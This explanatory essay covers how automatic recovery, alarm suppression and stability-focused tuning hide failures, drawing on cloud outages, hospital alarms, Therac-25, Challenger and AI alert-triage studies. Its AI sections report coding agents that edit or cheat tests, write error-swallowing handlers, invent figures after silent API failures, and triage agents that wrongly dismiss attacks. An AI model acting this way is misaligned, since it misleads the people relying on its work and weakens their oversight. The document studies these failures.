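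The constant changes overloaded the testing system. Its delays triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a location that appears to be broken. The failover took more working capacity out of service. Connection errors ended after engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., once EC2 had recovered. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a failover can remove.

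At AWS, the recovery mechanisms mostly made the fault worse. A month later, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage in which recovery made the fault harder to identify. One of its databases produced a new configuration file every five minutes, and the file was sometimes too large for the software to read, so the network kept failing and recovering. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, says this was very unusual for an internal error and at first led the company to suspect an attack.

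### Health checks that pass while users see errors

The AWS tests failed machines that worked, but it is harder to notice when a test passes a faulty machine. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) use the term "gray failure" for subtle faults that a system's failure detectors may miss even while the faults disrupt applications that depend on the system. In their experience running cloud services, these faults, rather than components that stop outright, cause most major breakdowns. Colyer, in *Gray failure*, lists some of their examples, including random packet loss, unreliable storage and severe slowdowns.

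Suppose a server drops 2% of requests at random. A health check sends it one request every ten seconds and takes it out of service after three failures in a row. Three consecutive failures take about 15 days to occur, on average. If a web page needs 50 requests to this server, 64% of page views run into at least one failure in the meantime. Retries would hide most of these failures from users, who would only find the page a little slow. The three-failure rule is meant to avoid false alarms, but it suppresses evidence in the same way as a program that reports an error only after three failed attempts.

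A check can also miss a fault because it runs too early. Before an outage on 29 October 2025, Microsoft sent a faulty configuration to its worldwide network in stages, with health checks during the rollout. Every check passed because the fault took effect only later. The system then saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which it keeps for recovery. Disease surveillance has a similar problem when data from an outbreak become part of the baseline used to detect later ones.

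Huang, Guo and their co-authors recommend closing the gap between what different components observe, and GitHub has taken some steps towards this. It now measures failures to merge, review and comment on code separately, because large numbers of successful page views could hide them in a combined figure (GitHub, 2026). Since 21 August 2026, it has also combined customer support complaints with automatic measurements to detect incidents.

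### Discarded exceptions

Retries and health checks usually leave some record. Code can also delete an error at the point where it occurs. When an operation can't finish, most programming languages raise an exception, a signal that stops normal execution until some part of the program, called a handler, deals with it. In the tank's monitoring program, a handler might look like this:

```
try:
    temperature = read_sensor()
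except Exception:
    temperature = 60.0
```

Whenever the program can't read the sensor, it uses 60 °C instead. While a cable is broken, the readings therefore look normal and the residual is close to zero.

For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The team's 2015 article of the same name reports that 92% of the catastrophic failures resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as an error handler that was empty or contained only a note to finish it later.

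The team wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for such handlers. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers later fixed or confirmed. Gulati (2018), in *Paper Summary*, quotes the team's estimate that fixing what Aspirator detects would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in four of the systems.

The sample started from failures that users had noticed, so it contains no discarded errors that did no harm. The 92% therefore does not show that most badly handled errors end in catastrophe. "Incorrect handling" also includes overreacting to minor errors, not just failing to report errors.

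A handler that substitutes a default value can help if the default is sensible and someone learns that it was used. On 10 August 2026, GitHub's AI assistant could not read the list of models it offers and fell back to a short default list. According to GitHub (2026), some users saw only one model for about an hour, and requests for the others failed with a "model not found" error. The message was misleading, because the models still existed and the fault was in the list.

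### Error-hiding code written by AI agents

AI coding agents use language models to write, run and correct code with little supervision. If someone asks an agent to stop the tank's program from crashing, the 60 °C handler satisfies the request. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how agents deal with errors, but few compared agents directly with people.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 41,374 cases of broad exception handling in code changes made with AI assistants, or 8.5% of all the problems it found. A broad handler catches every kind of error but may still record what it caught, so the count does not show how many of these handlers hide errors. Nor does the percentage show that people write fewer such handlers, because it covers only AI-written code.

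Coding agents also seldom test their error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 532 proposed changes in Java and 4,350 in Python, and found that tests missed 86.0% of the error-handling code in Java and 81.0% in Python. Those tests could all pass even if a handler discarded errors.

Agents can also invent data when a tool fails without an error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that look things up through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. An API might accept only one name for a category and return zero results for any other, without indicating that the name was wrong. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with zero results. After a silent failure, agents wrongly told the user that nothing existed in 41% of cases, and in 28% they did so without any caveat. In 12% they made up a figure.

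Agents tried another search term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and they did not find the missing data in any of those 11. They tried synonyms, such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but not the term the API uses. In one run, the agent dropped the search condition and received 42.6 million unfiltered results. This sample is small, and it covers agents' answers rather than the code they write.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system in which, over eight weeks, some errors turned into confident, well-written reports of crises that did not exist. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they blocked 87% from happening again. The most effective detector was a person reading the output.

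Programmers have also complained that newer assistants hide errors more than older ones. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a magazine article by Jamie Twiss, who ran a small, informal test in which he asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a missing column of data. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss argues that assistants increasingly write code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

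*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents cheat on tests. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 5 while the test expects 6. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Some agents edited the tests, while others used more elaborate tricks, such as redefining what a comparison means. The cheating rate depended on the wording of the prompt, the agent's access to the tests and whether it could try again after feedback.

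Evidence from everyday projects is weaker. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests and to add mocks, which replace a real component and return prepared answers. A mock sensor that always returns 60 °C would let the tank's program pass a test with no sensor connected. But mocks also have legitimate uses, and the study did not determine how many were avoidable.

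Hidden errors matter more when an agent continues from its own earlier work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 agent runs on 89 tasks and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. When asked to review code, the agents could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

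The same experiment found that agent-written code was nearly as good a basis for further work as human code if someone had verified it, so the weakness was more in checking the code than in writing it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that developers modify agent code less often than human code, but that when they do, it is more often to correct a mistake. Fewer changes may mean better code or less scrutiny. The paper also cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' proposed changes.

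### Reporting every recovery

Software that never recovers by itself can be worse. In June 2025, a Google Cloud program received a policy with unexpected blank fields. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the code lacked appropriate error handling, so the program crashed repeatedly around the world. At GitHub, by contrast, a supplier's fault on 27 August 2026 made more than half of the requests to one AI model fail, but users who had left model selection on automatic noticed nothing because their requests went to another model.

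A day earlier, too little automation had made a GitHub outage worse. A database became overloaded, and GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to cut incoming work at the first signs of stress. Engineers had to limit the traffic by hand and at first set the limits too high. GitHub plans to add a circuit breaker.

Programmers can keep automatic recovery without losing evidence of errors by counting every recovery and reporting the count. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and tries each one up to three times. If the share of attempts that fail rises from 1% to 2%, the number of requests that fail for users rises from one a day to eight, which nobody would notice, but the number of retries rises from about 10,000 to about 20,000. An alarm set at twice the usual number of retries would sound when 2% of attempts fail, whereas an alarm set to sound when 1% of requests fail for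 users would not sound until 21.5% of attempts fail.

The tank's handler could likewise record the reading as missing, store the reason and add one to a counter. The program could then alert the operator after several missing readings in a row. Someone still has to see the alert, and automated triage can filter it out. Programmers also need to test the handler by causing faults deliberately.

A useful report also includes how much spare capacity the recovery used up. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Teams service had connection problems and automatically moved its traffic to a gateway it shared with Exchange Online, the company's email service. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a Microsoft executive called this type of switch part of normal operations. But nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and its software had a latent defect from July. When North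 American demand peaked about 15 hours later, the gateway began to fail.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that the system then redirected requests from failing servers to the remaining ones, overloading those too. Redirection also helped Teams, which recovered earlier than Exchange Online by moving to another gateway. In an internal memo, a colleague of the executive whom ITPro quotes relayed the executive's comment that the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

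A count of recoveries includes only the failures that software detects. During the AWS outage, customers could not open support cases, although the support site had moved to another region. The site was designed to bypass the account data system if that system failed to respond. The system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users.

Detecting such failures requires checking a response's content as well as its status. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The catalogue ignores one of them and returns a normal response with the wrong number. A program could repeat the request without the second condition and treat an identical count as suspicious. The study found that the outcome depends far less on which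 language model the agent uses when the software around the agent decides what to do with a failed result.

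## Alarm suppression and the loss of human oversight

A count of automatic recoveries is useful only if someone acts when it rises. People who receive many alarms learn that most of them mean nothing, and they may start to dismiss the rest. Software that learns from their decisions can then dismiss those alarms too.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one event in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector raises an alarm for 99% of dangerous events (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). In a million events, it raises an alarm for 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are real.

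With b for the share of events that are dangerous, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Perfect sensitivity would add one real alarm per million events and leave this share almost unchanged. A lower false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per million events | Real alarms | Share that are real |
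|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 199 | 99 | 50% |

An operator who dismissed every alarm from the first detector without looking would be right 99% of the time. At 20 alarms a shift, a real one would come up about once every five shifts.

### Alarms in hospitals and control rooms

Intensive care units have a similar problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 adults in five units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. Correct alarms often required no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular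 tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings, which made several alarms audible that the manufacturer had left silent. One of these was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that some patients have all the time. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors report this rhythm only when it starts or stops.

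Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms caused by having too many of them. In 2010, a patient at a US hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody on duty in the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff may also turn alarms off. In a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 78% said that nuisance alarms lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. According to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, although only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response.

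It is less clear how quickly fatigue grows with the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established the exact relationship and that researchers disagree about how to measure fatigue. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but the sample was small and the nurses rated themselves. Video recordings from a Philadelphia children's hospital provide more direct evidence. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported in 2015 that nurses there responded more slowly after two hours with many unnecessary alarms than after two hours with few.

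Fewer alarms can go with better care. In 2014, Boston Medical Center reported that new settings on one cardiac unit had cut audible alarms by 89%. Staff missed no serious event, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by half. The report compared one unit before and after the change, so other causes are possible. An earlier study at Dartmouth's hospital in New Hampshire included comparison units. Staff there began monitoring surgical patients continuously, with deliberately wide alarm limits. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, while the comparison units showed no change. The continuous monitoring may have contributed as much to that gain as the small number of alarms.

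In process plants, alarms arrive in floods because one fault disturbs many measurements at once. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Later guidance from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, treats up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as manageable.

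### How dismissals become suppression rules

Analysts in security operations centres monitor computer networks for attacks, using software that produces far more alerts than they can investigate. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which staff ignored 62% of alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the data breach at the US retailer Target as an example of warnings missed among too many other alerts.

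The usual remedy is tuning, which means adding a rule to mute a type of alert after enough similar alerts have been dismissed and recorded as false alarms. The weak point is that the record has only two options, so an analyst who cannot explain an unfamiliar signal and finds no clear sign of harm files it as a false alarm.

Suppose a team mutes any type of alert after 40 dismissals in a row. If one alert in 100 of a given type is real, there is a 67% chance that none of the first 40 is real. If analysts also fail to recognise half of the real ones, the chance that they dismiss all 40 rises to 82%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is real, the team would need about 300 correct dismissals in a row. Once a type is muted, the team receives no more alerts of that type and has no further chance to notice the mistake.

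Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of tuning detection rules on a simulated company network with 26 kinds of attack. The original rules found 69% of the attacks and raised 4,310 false alarms a day. A tuned version learned which rules kept firing on harmless activity by particular users or machines, and muted those rules for them. It found 60% of the attacks and raised 62 false alarms a day.

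Most teams would accept that exchange. But the tuned version found 85% of the familiar attacks and only 22% of attacks of ten kinds that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The experiment does not show how much of that difference came from muting and how much from writing the rules with the familiar attacks in mind.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system in use at the security company Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would investigate a new alert, mainly from how often analysts investigated similar ones in the previous 1, 7 and 30 days. If the probability is low enough, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

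As precautions, Sophos's system does not train on alerts it closed itself, and it sends analysts a sample of every type of alert it would otherwise have closed. From that sample, Turcotte and colleagues estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also set off an alert that the system kept. Both exceptions came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

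These are good results, but the audit measures agreement with the analysts. An alert that nobody adds to an investigation is immediately labelled benign. If analysts dismiss a new kind of attack because they do not recognise it, the model learns to dismiss it too, and the analysts who check the sample are likely to approve closing the alert. Clients provide a partial safeguard because they report most mislabelled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues also propose giving more weight to labels that several analysts agree on. That would reduce careless mistakes but would not help with a signal that none of them recognises.

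### Error messages on the Therac-25

Operators can also learn to dismiss an alarm when no software is learning from their behaviour. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. In a 1993 investigation, the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal. Earlier models had physical interlocks that prevented such overdoses, but AECL relied on software for much of that protection on the Therac-25.

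When something went wrong, the screen showed the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers. Many faults only paused the treatment, and the operator could resume it by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Most of these pauses were harmless. At one clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator at another said she had been taught that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

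In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the same thing kept happening until the machine shut down after the fifth pause. A technician found nothing wrong with it. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

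AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small position switch, changed the design and announced that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. It had attributed the accident to a familiar kind of component failure without evidence.

The following March, a machine in Tyler, Texas, paused with "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, when he had received a huge overdose. The operator pressed P, and the beam hit him again. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same message appeared during another patient's treatment at the clinic, and that patient also died.

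The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the message. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, the software could miss the change and leave parts of the machine set up for different treatments. The operator had become fast at the keyboard through practice, so she triggered a fault that slower testers had not.

Operators normally pressed P after a pause, and on almost every other day that had been the right response. Messages for harmless and lethal faults looked much alike, so operators could not tell when the habit had become dangerous.

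### O-rings and the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an entire organisation can come to accept a warning sign. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it.

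The design of the space shuttle's boosters assumed that hot gas would never damage the O-rings sealing their joints. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They tested how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that the damage was well within that limit. More damage occurred on later flights, and each time the engineers found reasons to accept it. In 1985, gas burned through a primary ring and reached the backup. NASA then placed a formal restriction on further launches, but waived it for every flight that followed.

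Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but each decision to accept some damage became the precedent for the next. A long run of safe flights seemed to support these decisions, although it was weak evidence. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row, the number before Challenger's last, would be 8%.

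On the night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. They compared temperatures mainly on flights with damaged rings, and the pattern looked unclear. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without ring damage. Rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder, but on only three of twenty at 66 °F (19 °C) or warmer. The company's managers had overruled their engineers before anyone made that comparison.

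A machine with a moving baseline also comes to treat repeated damage as normal, but automatically. At NASA, people measured the O-ring erosion, discussed it and wrote down why they accepted it. The evidence stayed on file even as they reinterpreted it, so engineers could still challenge the decision the night before the launch. But a written justification can make an anomaly harder to reopen, because anyone who objects must overturn a decision that experts have approved.

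Maintenance records can similarly become less effective as warnings when engineers close each entry separately, as they did with the 65 autothrottle problems logged on the Sriwijaya Air jet.

### What automation does to its supervisors

Automation complacency is a tendency to monitor a system too little because it usually works. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews experiments on how well people notice that automation has failed. In one by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered a target and managed fuel by hand while watching an engine display. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the problems themselves, but less than 40% when automation handled the problems and they had to catch its failures. Trained pilots did somewhat better, but detected less than 60%. In another experiment, people caught fewer failures the more reliable the automation was.

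Whether pilots notice a failure also depends on its type. In a 1968 simulator study described by Gawron, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered it off course. A warning light reduced the number missed. In a later study, pilots took 1 to 5 seconds to react to a sudden roll, but 13 to 263 seconds to notice that an attitude indicator was slowly drifting.

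Ephrath and Curry found the opposite of complacency when they tested 15 professional pilots on simulated landings in 1977. The pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand, not on the automated one. To explain this, Rouse later suggested that controlling a system by hand helps people notice faults if the controls provide useful cues and the workload is low, but otherwise takes attention away from monitoring. Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory, so the 70% and 40% figures apply to particular tasks, not to supervision in general.

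Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a computerised aid for choosing routes. People who had relied on full automation took in the basic facts about as well as others but understood their significance less well, and they took longer to decide when the aid failed.

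The way a support program delivers advice can also affect what people do. In an experiment with 30 maritime students, also in Gawron's review, one group had to enter readings before the program suggested a diagnosis, while another received the diagnosis automatically. Both groups got the same advice, but the students who received it automatically took more wrong actions. When the students later worked without the support, those who had entered readings also solved problems more systematically.

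Operators who are out of practice find it even harder to take over. Bainbridge, who described how controllers camouflage gradual failures, also warned that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine control. Bainbridge recommended regular manual operation or simulator training, but noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

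In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. But many had more trouble with the mental work that computers usually do for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors' skills can decline within months of starting to use AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

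Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating operators as the unreliable part of a system. They argue that people can make up for gaps in design by departing from the expected way of working. Their example is a team of anaesthetists who rearranged a new monitor's display before every operation because its standard layout did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not refute the experiments, but it is a reason to check what a system showed its operators before blaming inattention.

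### AI systems that close alerts

Security teams have begun using language models to review alerts first, and some of these models can search activity logs before deciding. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each agent received the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a test network, and 225 of those alerts belonged to the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records and had to dismiss each alert or pass it to an analyst. The best of the five dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

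Many of these mistakes followed a search that found nothing. One design, which searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search succeeded. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or time. Because most alerts were harmless, dismissing them after an empty search usually looked correct. Across all five designs, 937 such dismissals were correct and 211 were wrong.

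Agents became less accurate when asked to check their own work. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. Agents also searched no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissal may end all further review.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five.

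The test was narrow, however, because two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that forwarded only those two types would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the redesigned system. Nobody could have known that rule in advance, but the redesigned system's result may not carry over to attacks that look more like ordinary activity.

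Canale's simulation included many more kinds of attack and newer models. The detectors had found 39 attacks before a language model reviewed their alerts. The table shows how many of those attacks had no alert left after the review.

| Review by | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
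| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

A filter with these error rates would cut the false alarms in the opening example from 9,999 to about 1,000 and raise the share of alarms that are real from 1% to about 5% or 6%. An analyst would find the queue much more useful, but the number of real events missed would rise from 1 in 100 to between 32 and 45 in 100.

The model dismissed far fewer real attacks when fixed rules limited which alerts it could close. In Canale's complete system, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. On three new simulated networks, it dismissed four attacks. The detectors found only 17% of attacks of unfamiliar types, and later review could not recover the rest.

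Canale also trained a small model to review alerts and found that rewards could make it more likely to dismiss them. The reward was +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, +0.5 for sending a real attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being real, closing it yields an average reward of 1 − 2p and sending it to review yields 0.5p, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. In six training runs, the figure rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the reward is the likely reason but could not test this directly.

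Other results range from excellent to worse than chance. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts in a set of 50 real and 50 false ones. It made no mistakes on the false alerts, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. If one event in 10,000 is real, even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real event. In a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 found four of the five real attacks. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that ranked groups of alerts so that analysts could review the top quarter. That quarter contained 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with about 25% expected from random selection and 42.4% from simply ranking groups by their number of alerts. The model saw only alert types and rough counts, which may explain much of its failure.

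Having a person review the machine's alerts can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause real attacks to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates what happens if analysts review every alert and judge correctly 90% of the time. The share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays at 90% however many alerts arrive, which the hospital evidence makes doubtful.

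Tsegai's and Canale's teams could count every wrong dismissal because they knew from recorded labels or the simulation which alerts were real. A working security centre doesn't have this information, so it learns about a wrongly closed alert only if someone checks a sample of closed alerts, as Sophos does, or if the attack becomes visible in some other way.

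## Why optimising for stability leads to missed anomalies

A team tunes its monitor using counts of false alarms and of missed events it later discovered. Those counts leave out attacks that nobody recognised, so a setting that scores well on both may still lead to greater losses than one that scores worse.

### The missing term in the tuning objective

Engineers usually tune a monitor by looking for the setting with the lowest measured cost:

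measured cost = cost of false alarms + cost of known missed events

Known events are those with a label, such as a fault that a mechanic confirmed or an attack that someone planted in a test. An unrecognised event has no label, so missing it adds nothing to the measured cost. Catching it can even raise the measured cost, because an analyst who can't explain the alarm may record it as false. The true cost has one more term:

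true cost = measured cost + cost of unrecognised missed events

In an invented example, an unrecognised event costs €100,000. Setting A misses an average of 0.05 such events a month and setting B misses 0.2. The figures in the table are in euros a month.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5,000 | 500 |
| Known missed events | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| **Measured cost** | 7,000 | 3,500 |
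| Unrecognised missed events | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| **True cost** | 12,000 | 23,500 |

B has half the measured cost of A but almost twice the true cost. Each month, B saves €3,500 on the measured items but misses 0.15 more unrecognised events, so it would be the better choice if each missed event cost less than about €23,300.

A trial would probably not reveal the mistake. B misses one unrecognised event every five months on average, so if these events are independent, a three-month trial has a 55% chance of containing none. Any that do occur affect the comparison only if somebody identifies them later.

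Leaving unrecognised events out of the measured loss makes the tuned threshold too high, provided that a higher threshold always means fewer false alarms and more missed events, both known and unrecognised. At the threshold with the lowest measured loss, a tiny reduction barely changes that loss, because the extra false alarms roughly offset the benefit of catching more known events. But the lower threshold also catches more unrecognised events, so the true loss falls. This argument can't show how far the tuned threshold is from the best one, and the difference may be trivial.

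Engineers can't safely assume that a monitor misses unfamiliar events only as often as familiar ones, because Canale's tuned rules missed unfamiliar attacks far more often. Training an AI model against a monitor carries a related risk, because it can remove the signs that the monitor relies on and leave the behaviour in place.

### Suppressed variation in ecosystems

A stronger claim is that suppressing variation, unlike changing an alarm threshold, alters the process being monitored and makes it more likely to collapse.

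In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that an ecosystem becomes less resilient to outside shocks when managers narrow its natural range of variation. They proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should preserve critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Suppose dead wood in a forest builds up at one tonne per hectare a year and a small fire clears it every ten years. No fire then has more than ten tonnes per hectare to burn. If crews put out every small fire for 50 years, the first one they fail to put out has 50 tonnes per hectare to burn.

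Holling and Meffe also describe agencies that succeed at first, then cut research and monitoring and concentrate on controlling the resource more efficiently. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on the steady supply and demands more control. A forest agency, for example, might stop measuring dead wood during the decades when it accumulates.

Holling and Meffe support this with examples from resource management, but such histories rarely isolate the effect of stabilisation. People once proposed hatcheries as a remedy for declining Pacific salmon, but assessments of the Columbia River basin now list them among the main causes of the decline, along with habitat loss, overfishing and dams. That list does not show how much of the harm came from trying to keep the supply steady. *The Pathology of Command and Control* adds that even the theory's founding works state it "somewhat inconsistently and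 informally", which makes it hard to test.

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tests a more precise version of this idea with computer models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. Each model has a threshold beyond which the ecosystem shifts to a worse state. The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus pollution feeds algae. The lake is reliably clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters it each year. From 1.47 to 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the water and the sediment, and above 1.84 grams the lake becomes permanently murky.

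The simulated manager adjusted the discharge from a source such as a sewage plant to offset recent shocks. The adjustments reduced variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer periods. The lake then lost its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without the adjustments.

A simpler rule shows how smoothing can shift variation from one timescale to another. Suppose a wet year adds 10 tonnes of phosphorus to a lake's usual load and a dry year subtracts 10. To make each year more like the one before, a manager adds 60% of last year's natural deviation to this year's load. If wet and dry years alternate, each wet year brings 10 − 6 = 4 extra tonnes. In a run of wet years, each year after the first brings 10 + 6 = 16. The load varies less when wet and dry years alternate, but a long wet spell pushes the lake further towards its threshold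 than it would have without the rule.

The other two models gave similar results. The fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate when the manager smoothed either the environmental shocks or the catch. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so heavier fishing explains part of that result. On the cattle range, when the manager controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady, the grass collapsed with fewer cattle. When the manager instead reduced slow variation and accepted more change from year to year, grass remained plentiful at every stocking level tested.

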